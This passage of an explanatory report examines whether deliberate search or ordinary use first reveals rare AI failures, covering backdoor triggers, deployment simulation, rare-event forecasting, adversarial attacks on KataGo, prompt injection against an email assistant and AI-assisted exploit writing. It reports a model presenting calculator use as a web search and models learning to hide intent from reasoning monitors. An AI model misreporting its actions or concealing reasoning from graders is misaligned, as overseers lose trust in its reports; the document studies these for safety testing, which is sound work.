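Suppose that people use the model a billion times a day and searchers make 10,000 attempts. If users recognise and report every occurrence, the right side is 100,000, so an attempt has to be more than 100,000 times as likely as an ordinary use to produce the misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour happens once in a million uses, more than one attempt in ten would have to succeed. If it happens more often than once in 100,000 uses, searchers could never be more likely than users to find it first, because *q* cannot be greater than 1.

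If users recognise and report only one occurrence in 10,000, the right side falls to 10. Searchers then need only raise the odds just over tenfold, which for the once-in-a-million misbehaviour means slightly more than one success in 100,000 attempts. The fuzz study showed, using random characters, that this doesn't require much skill.

Even when search is more likely to find a misbehaviour first, an accident may reveal it sooner. If reports and successful attempts arrive independently at steady rates, the chance that search comes first is *Sq*/(*Sq* + *Npr*). When *Sq* is twice *Npr*, this chance is two in three. Before a model's release, *N* is close to zero, so almost anything that people find will come from deliberate search.

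The inequality compares two waiting times, but both of them may be hopelessly long. Suppose somebody plants a backdoor whose trigger is a sequence of eight random tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 of them. There are 50,000⁸ possible sequences, so chance would hit the right one about once in 4 × 10³⁷ tries. Even if each of the billion daily uses contained 10,000 different sequences, the expected wait would be about 10²² years. A searcher who guesses at random has no better odds per guess and makes far fewer guesses. Only the person who planted the trigger is likely to know it, unless somebody finds it by another route, for example in the training data. (The triggers of real backdoors are often much simpler.)

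### Four tests

Nobody will know all five quantities for a real misbehaviour, but we can often judge roughly which are large and which small. That gives four tests of whether search or accident is likely to reveal the misbehaviour first: how rare the trigger is, how visible the failure is, what an attacker gains, and what access the search needs.

How rare a failure is in ordinary use limits how much more likely an attacker can make it. If it happens in one conversation in fifty, even a perfect attack is only fifty times as likely to cause it as ordinary use. A skilled attacker could raise the odds far more for a failure that happens once in a billion conversations.

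Visibility determines *r*. A user who loses every file on a desktop will complain, while one who gets undeserved praise probably won't. The searcher has an advantage because he knows what he is trying to cause and can check whether it happened. The developer also has to act on a user's report. Anderson mentions Adams's finding that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. If a developer waits for an eighth report, discovery by accident takes about eight times as long, much as if *r* were divided by eight.

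The attacker's gain matters because it affects how many attempts people make. If nobody has a reason to look for a failure, *S* is zero and search cannot find it, however easy it would be to find. Researchers look for failures that no criminal would profit from, but they have limited time and also choose what to study. The number of people searching can also jump without the system becoming any weaker. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*, which left students in Germany with no legal way to watch it. Anderson recalls that they put considerable energy into breaking the scrambling.

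Access affects both the number of attempts and their chance of success. A stranger needs only the user's address to attack the email assistant described earlier. Other attacks may require thousands of queries, a copy of the model's weights or a way to tamper with its training data. Anderson's result about source code implies that an obstacle matters less when it slows everyone down equally. He cites an estimate that bugs in mature software are perhaps three to five times harder to find without the source code, but over time this cancels out if attackers and defenders have the same difficulty. With a language model, the difficulty is often unequal, because the developer has the weights and the records of use, while an outsider may have only a chat window.

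By these tests, an attacker will probably be the first to find a serious failure in the email assistant. Few ordinary messages contain a harmful instruction, the user may not see the assistant obey one, and the stolen correspondence could be worth a lot. The flattering assistant is harder to predict. Its trigger is very common, which makes accidental discovery more likely, but users seldom recognise the failure and attackers have little reason to look for it. The failure could last a long time unless somebody decides to measure it.

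### Where the model is too simple

Attempts are not independent. A searcher who gets half of what he wanted can adjust his next attempt, so *q* rises as he learns. But 10,000 attempts based on the same idea are far less likely to succeed than 10,000 different ones. Brady and colleagues describe how a team of testers improves a program quickly and then finds less and less, until a second tester takes over and soon finds several important bugs. They recommend having different testers work in parallel, because each will then find bugs more often.

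One discovery can also lead to many others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash card PINs for some twenty years, with little attention from outsiders, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. People soon found many more, and Anderson says the technology became largely ineffective. Both *S* and *q* rose together, so a steady daily rate of attempts poorly describes what happens after a first success.

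Ordinary text isn't random either, so a trigger that would be extremely improbable as a random sequence may be quite common in practice. Some sequences of eight tokens occur in many conversations every day because they belong to a proverb or a standard form, while almost all the others never occur. A trigger may also be common only among certain people, such as lawyers or speakers of one language, just as the Pentium's error rate depended heavily on what its owner was calculating.

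The natural rate can change suddenly when people start using a system in a new way. Bishop shows the field record of a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped sharply after about five weeks of use. He suggests that the move from field trials to full operation might have caused the drop. A chat model's use changes similarly when it gains access to email, because it starts to receive text from strangers as well as from its user.

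A more basic difficulty is that a language model doesn't contain a list of separate bugs. The *K*/*t* rule assumes that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged. This is doubtful even for ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Developers often correct a model's behaviour by training it further, which can unintentionally change other behaviours. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a language model's failure rate to follow *K*/*t*. The inequality assumes less, because it deals with one misbehaviour at a time and only needs the rates to stay roughly steady while people are looking. But developers replace their models often, so even that may not hold for a very rare failure.

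## What ordinary use can reveal, and how rare a failure it can show

The simple model above used invented natural rates, but a developer with millions of stored conversations can measure real ones, and can even estimate them for a model it has not yet released. These estimates work fairly well for misbehaviours that occur at least once in some tens of thousands of conversations. For rarer ones, developers have to extrapolate, or deliberately make the failure more likely and then correct the estimate for that change.

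### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, chose messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model checked the answers for 20 known misbehaviours, and an automated audit looked for others not on the list. After a model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

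The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat. The 20 misbehaviours ranged from extremist content to lying about using a tool, and most were rare. With GPT-5.4, for example, the graders found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 answers and forbidden content about self-harm in about 4.

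The OpenAI team filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the launch. It then improved the method and filed new ones on 20 April, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so hindsight could not have shaped them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and the earlier models that the team studied in retrospect. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 7.

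The simulation did about as well overall as a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simpler forecast was closer on 9 of the 20 misbehaviours, and slightly closer on average by the measure the team had chosen in advance. Many rates had hardly changed. Where a rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a warning, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

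The researchers found only one new kind of misalignment in the whole period, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal or a task check without doing what was intended. A user who got the right total would have had little reason to complain. The automated audit finds the behaviour in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have used it to catch the problem before the release. But the researchers ran this test in retrospect, and calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the data, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer ones.

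The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates didn't match the original ones, so the replay must have differed from the live system in some way that affected the model's behaviour. Without that difference, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

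Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' outputs for 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. The simulating model worked from a copy of the code and a record of past outputs. A judging model mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

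Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this approach with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges without tools, and a replay can reveal only the failures that its conversations trigger.

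### Finding failures from users' reactions

A developer can also look for misbehaviour by studying how users respond. In the work that Sheahan describes, AI judges searched stored conversations for users whose mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. This signal is modest, but a developer can use it without first listing the failures to look for.

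Some of the users had said exactly what was wrong. One had asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but the program deleted entire rows. Another waited for hours because the assistant had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. In other cases the judge detected a problem that the user apparently had not noticed. It flagged one conversation because the user seemed distressed, and found that the assistant had helped write what looked like a romance scam. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, because the distress was in the message the user wanted to send.

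The method depends on a failure making people unhappy. The bakery owner whose plan the assistant called inspired would probably leave the conversation happy, so nothing would draw a judge's attention to the failure. More capable judges are better at diagnosis, as GPT-5 was than two older models in Sheahan's tests, but something still has to direct them to a conversation.

### How many conversations it takes

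If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of ordinary conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all miss it is about e^(−*np*). A developer therefore needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 conversations would probably include a failure that happens three times in 100,000, but could easily miss a rarer one. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

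Discovering a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 answers sampled from real GPT-5.4 traffic for new misbehaviours, and assumed that their audit would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000.

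*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next use will show a kind of failure testers have never seen. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. The method builds on an idea from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. If many of the kinds seen so far have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

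In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, a judging model and a clustering program identified 538 kinds of failure. At most 1,033 of the sessions had failed, so the average kind appeared in fewer than two of them. With perfect labels, testers had to examine 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. This limit covers all the unseen failures together and ignores how bad they are. A developer could lower it to one in a thousand and still have missed a disastrous failure that happens once in 100 million uses.

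### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers usually record only whether a model failed, which discards useful information. A model may refuse two questions in a test, even though it would refuse one every time and answer the other once in a hundred tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet occurred in their tests.

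They began by measuring each input's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces a given behaviour when the model answers once. The risk in a large deployment depends on how high *p* gets for the worst inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs gives a fair idea of the worst one in 1,000, but a deployment with 100,000 inputs will probably include a worse one.

To estimate how much worse, they converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score spreads out probabilities near zero and near one, which would otherwise bunch together. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, then predicts a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S* is the fraction of inputs that score above ψ, the logarithm of *S* falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises:

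log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fitted the line, whose slope *a* is negative, to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it. One input in *n* should then score above −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting that score back gives a probability.

In the invented example below, the score rises by one whenever the number of inputs grows tenfold. A tester with 1,000 inputs would observe the first two rows and forecast the others.

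| The worst one input in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 69% |

Every input in the test works less than 10% of the time, but the forecast is that the best of 100,000 inputs would work more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and measured how four Anthropic models responded. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases over a wider range of test sizes. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with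 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was one particular harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, and its forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more often than it failed. The researchers also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in other settings.

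The method assumes that inputs in deployment resemble those in the test, only in greater number. That may be reasonable for ordinary use if people's habits don't change much, but it describes attackers poorly, because they will change their requests when they fail.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many tries, because an input that fails once in 10,000 tries will usually pass a test of a few hundred. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the likeliest word at each step, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of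 them.

The researchers' more efficient method uses importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless answers, and push the copy's activity in the harmful direction as it writes. The copy then produces many harmful answers, and the researchers calculate how likely the original model was to write each one. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is a half divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

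Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by training the copy's weights to make the rare event more likely. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the failure to build their copy, so their method can be used when nobody has produced one. They measured events as rare as one in a billion. For some of the events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the training. So far they have tried it only on two small models, and many of the events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing, because the researchers needed to know the true probability to check the results.

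Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which most outsiders lack. Someone must also choose the input and define the failure, so the methods can show that a model will occasionally answer a known dangerous question but won't find one that nobody has thought of. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

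Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the input instead, and need only a model's answers. They start with random strings of text, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, make small changes to them and repeat. If one string in ten passes each stage, the probability of passing four stages is about one in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write extremely long answers. But people don't type random strings, and the researchers warn that their figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

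### A rare failure that gives no warning

Jones and colleagues' forecast works when the worst inputs are more extreme versions of common ones, but some failures come from a different kind of input. For example, a model might behave well on everything except one obscure file format, and no number of ordinary requests would come close to triggering the failure.

Suppose that each use has a chance ε of hitting such a hidden failure, independently of the others. A developer tests the model *m* times before release, and the public then uses it *N* times. The chance that the tests miss the failure and the public meets it is

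(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

The first part is the chance that every test misses the failure, and the second is the chance that at least one later use triggers it. If ε is one in 100 million, and there are a million tests and a billion later uses, the first chance is about 99.0% and the second is about 99.995%. Their product is a 99% chance that the developer releases the model without seeing the failure and somebody then encounters it. On average, the failure would happen ten times over the billion uses.

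With the same amounts of testing and use, the result stays above 95% for any ε between one in 300 million and one in 20 million. The developer would need about 300 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-100-million failure before release, whereas people can use a popular model a billion times in a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this also undermines the straight-line forecast. If the test contains none of the rare inputs, the line describes only the common ones and can be far too low. They tried the forecast on real WildChat messages marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast. A cleverer formula might not help, because a model's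 behaviour on common inputs may contain no information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training models so that their worst failures follow the line. This worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones.

Deliberate search has a clear advantage here. A tester who suspects the file format can try it directly, and ε then hardly matters.

### Whether anyone would notice

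The search inequality treats visibility separately from rarity because a failure that happens ten times in a billion uses will become known only if one of the affected users notices and reports it. If the failure is a plausible false figure in a report, perhaps nobody will, and it could be thousands of times more common and still go unreported.

Automated graders can see some things that users can't, such as the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they check for misaligned behaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the forecasts became only slightly worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, roughly tripled. The reasoning can show doubts that the answer leaves out, which helps the grader judge whether the model hid them.

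Developers could lose this source of evidence. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intent. Training could teach them to hide it. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model may stop mentioning it but keep taking it. The graders would then report fewer shortcuts even though the model's behaviour had not improved.

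## How attackers search, and what their finds say about normal behaviour

A developer who replays stored conversations is limited to the inputs users happened to send, while someone searching for failures can choose each input and use the result to choose the next. This makes it easy to find some failures that ordinary use would be very unlikely to reveal. But a failure found only through such a search may be weak evidence of how the system behaves the rest of the time.

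### Why search does better than chance

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and a thief who works through them will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicks faintly whenever a dial is in the right place, he can set one dial at a time and needs 40 attempts at most. Similarly, blind guessing is hopeless against the eight-token backdoor described earlier, but 400,000 tries would be enough if the model's behaviour changed slightly with each correct token. A well-made backdoor produces no such signal, but many other failures do. If rewording a request lowers a model's refusal rate from 100% to 99%, a searcher who can measure the difference will keep that rewording and build on it.

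Someone who has the model's weights gets much better hints. Training works by calculating how a small change to each weight would alter the network's output, and a searcher can run the same calculation on the input instead. The result, called a gradient, shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output and in which direction. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, and a searcher without the weights might have to alter them one at a time to learn which ones matter. The gradient gives this information for all of them at once, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. It is less useful for text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the searcher can only use the gradient to pick possible replacements and must then test them.

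An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly, which alone can be enough to make a language model misbehave, as Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling showed. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so a weakness in one model often exists in another. An attacker can therefore do the long search on a model he controls and try only the result on somebody else's. The other model's developer then sees a handful of attempts instead of thousands.

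### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a program released in 2019 that was then the strongest publicly available. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible positions, using a neural network to suggest promising continuations and estimate who is ahead. When it examines 4,096 positions a move, it is much stronger than any human.

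The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it only against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that always loses learns slowly, so the researchers started it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

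The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game with KataGo behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

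They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. At first it won by capturing large groups of various shapes, but it still lost to opponents that looked ahead. Later in training it settled on one shape, a ring. It led KataGo to build a large group that encircled some of the adversary's stones, then filled the ring's liberties from inside and outside. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

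This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick well enough to use it without a computer. According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring in all 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, and won 14 of them. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. A post in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* says that a player ranked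 5 kyu, an ordinary club standard, had reported success with the trick about two months before Pelrine's wins reached the news.

The weakness also appeared in two other superhuman programs. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, commenting on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank in the top 250, yet this researcher, a self-described weak amateur, beats the adversary.

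### Who had seen the ring before

Thousands of people had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Much of the reason is that the position it depends on is rare. David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a large ring of stones whose survival is in doubt probably arises in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. The adversary could create such a ring and win with it in nearly every game, making it about a thousand times more common, or more, than in normal play.

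KataGo had rarely seen such rings either. Self-play, rather like the random testing in Anderson's model, removes the weaknesses that come up often and leaves the others. Wu thinks the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works for a group with loose ends, but in a ring the totals keep circling and the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimated that this crude method still works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. To test his explanation, he edited positions that KataGo misjudged. The mistake disappeared when he broke the ring but remained when he changed other features.

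People had, however, noticed the misjudgement itself. Wu recalled in RobertJasiek's thread that somebody first found it in about 2020 or 2021, and that he then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, a program called MiniGo, which all made the same mistake. He doesn't say how that person found it. Players knew it from the "two-headed dragon", a rare kind of group that survives because it loops back on itself. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, had also listed blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs.

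One related find was certainly an accident. In August 2021, *a rare katago l&d issue* (mathmo, 2021) described a game that KataGo had played against itself. mathmo was looking through the game and wondered why Black had resigned. Black could have killed a large white group, but KataGo kept scoring the position as a big win for White until mathmo had played it out to the end. Nobody in the discussion identified the shape as a ring. Wu replied that more training should eventually fix such cases, and sooner if he added positions from this game.

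The ring thus resembles rowhammer and the early buffer overflows. Users had seen the symptom and reasonably treated it as a rare inaccuracy. Wu later described the adversary as only "the first time someone automated a bot" to aim for such positions. But the adversary showed that an opponent could force the error at will, and that one such error was enough to lose to a beginner's strategy.

### How the defences fared

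In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions he had picked by hand. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

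| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

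The attackers needed little computing. A little extra training raised the old ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version from zero to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row used less than 5% as much as its victim. The defences still helped, since that attacker won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions a move. Training against any one known attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

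The transformer's losses count against part of Wu's explanation, because he had blamed the original type of network for making rings hard to learn. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' announcement of the results, Wu, who develops KataGo, puts most weight on the shortage of examples. Rings differ in size, in what they enclose and in how many liberties each group has, so the number of combinations is enormous. Each adversary finds one or two that work and then stops searching. To a human these are all one simple trick, which a novice can learn to avoid in a few minutes. The program apparently learns them as separate cases, so each round of training protects it against some rings but leaves it vulnerable to others.

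### Freak inputs or ordinary errors

Researchers had argued about what such finds mean well before the Go experiment, mostly over image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Hundreds of papers followed, and many presented defences against these tiny changes as a gain in security.

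Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, thought most of these defences addressed "toy games" that matched no real security problem. They asked what an actual attacker wants, what he knows and what he is free to do. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate visible changes. A classifier that resists every invisible change might therefore still fail to stop him.

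A similar doubt applies to searches on language models. An optimiser can find a prompt that makes a model misbehave but that no user would ever send, so the rate of that failure in normal use is practically zero. Jones and colleagues start their forecasts from ordinary queries. They treat optimising a prompt, or training the model further to bring out a behaviour, as other ways to look for rare failures. Each approach relies on an assumption about how its results carry over to real use, and they think developers will make better decisions if they weigh these assumptions against each other.

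Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave the main argument on the other side. They added random noise to pictures, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and measured how often classifiers got them wrong. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, that the noise changes each number in the picture by a typical amount σ, and that the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy pictures wrong. The distance *d* from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

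*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the curve below it. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. But noise changes all 3,072 numbers at once, so a typical noisy picture lies 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times as far. Noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions that hardly matter, while a searcher puts the whole change into the one that does.

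The formula also shows how little a defender gains by reducing random errors. The first row below is Ford and colleagues' example, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Error rate on noisy pictures | Distance to nearest error | Typical noisy picture is farther by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

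A classifier that makes ten million times fewer mistakes in noise thus moves its nearest error less than three times as far away.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several classifiers and found most of them at roughly the predicted distances. In the cross-sections they drew, errors from noise and errors from deliberate search lay in the same connected region. They also applied a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy pictures wrong, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within the distance *d* of an error. For these classifiers, then, the mistakes they already make in noise are enough to explain the nearby adversarial errors.

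The two papers, which share Justin Gilmer as an author, conflict less than they may seem to. Neither treats tiny, invisible changes as a special kind of failure. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defender should worry about whatever inputs an attacker can really use, and Ford and colleagues conclude that the defender should also measure how the classifier handles ordinary corruption. The second paper also has a limit. It connects adversarial errors to mistakes on noisy pictures, but a classifier that makes those mistakes might still do very well on the clean pictures that most of its users supply.

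Go partly supports both views. KataGo misjudged rings in natural positions as well as in the adversary's games, so the attack enlarged an ordinary error rather than creating a new one. But KataGo's results in normal play gave no indication of how bad the weakness was. The gift attack in the table is stranger. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The same arrangement is fairly common in real games and harmless there, because the moves occur in a different order and the rule doesn't apply. Go also supports a point Gilmer and colleagues made about whether the attacker or the defender goes first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them, which is why fixed attacks on KataGo were easy to stop. An attacker who can adapt to the finished defence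 is much harder to beat.

### Language models and agents

The geometry doesn't carry over neatly to language models, since text has no equivalent of adding slightly more noise. We can still ask whether the worst inputs are extreme versions of common ones, and the results so far are mixed. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the worst requests mostly continued the pattern of the milder ones, but the worst of the toxic messages that Schwarzer and Niekum studied did not.

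A searcher can often tell which kind of failure he has found by changing the input step by step until it looks like something a user would write, much as Wu edited his Go positions. If the model still misbehaves after the request has been made plain, ordinary users will probably meet the failure too. A failure that needs an exact string of gibberish is weak evidence of how the model will behave with those users.

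It may still matter a great deal for security. The argument from rarity depends on inputs arriving by chance, but an agent that reads email or web pages receives some of its inputs from people who want it to fail. Gilmer and colleagues would call many of these attacks unconstrained, because the attacker can write anything. If only the email assistant reads the stranger's invoice closely, the text doesn't have to look innocent.

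It is unclear how far the Go results apply to language models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system, because the program plays far better than any human, has few legal moves, and trains entirely by playing against an opponent. Language models have none of these advantages to the same degree.

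### Searching is getting cheaper

The ring attack took a research team, a specially designed training method and more than 2,000 days of processor time. AI systems can now do much of the search for flaws in ordinary software. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Finding an unknown flaw may cost much more, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look.

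GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Such models are not far behind the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in general capability over the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

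An attacker can use an open model as a tool, so a skill that only closed models have in spring may be available to him by winter, and no company could then withdraw it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes this argument about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. It cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used.

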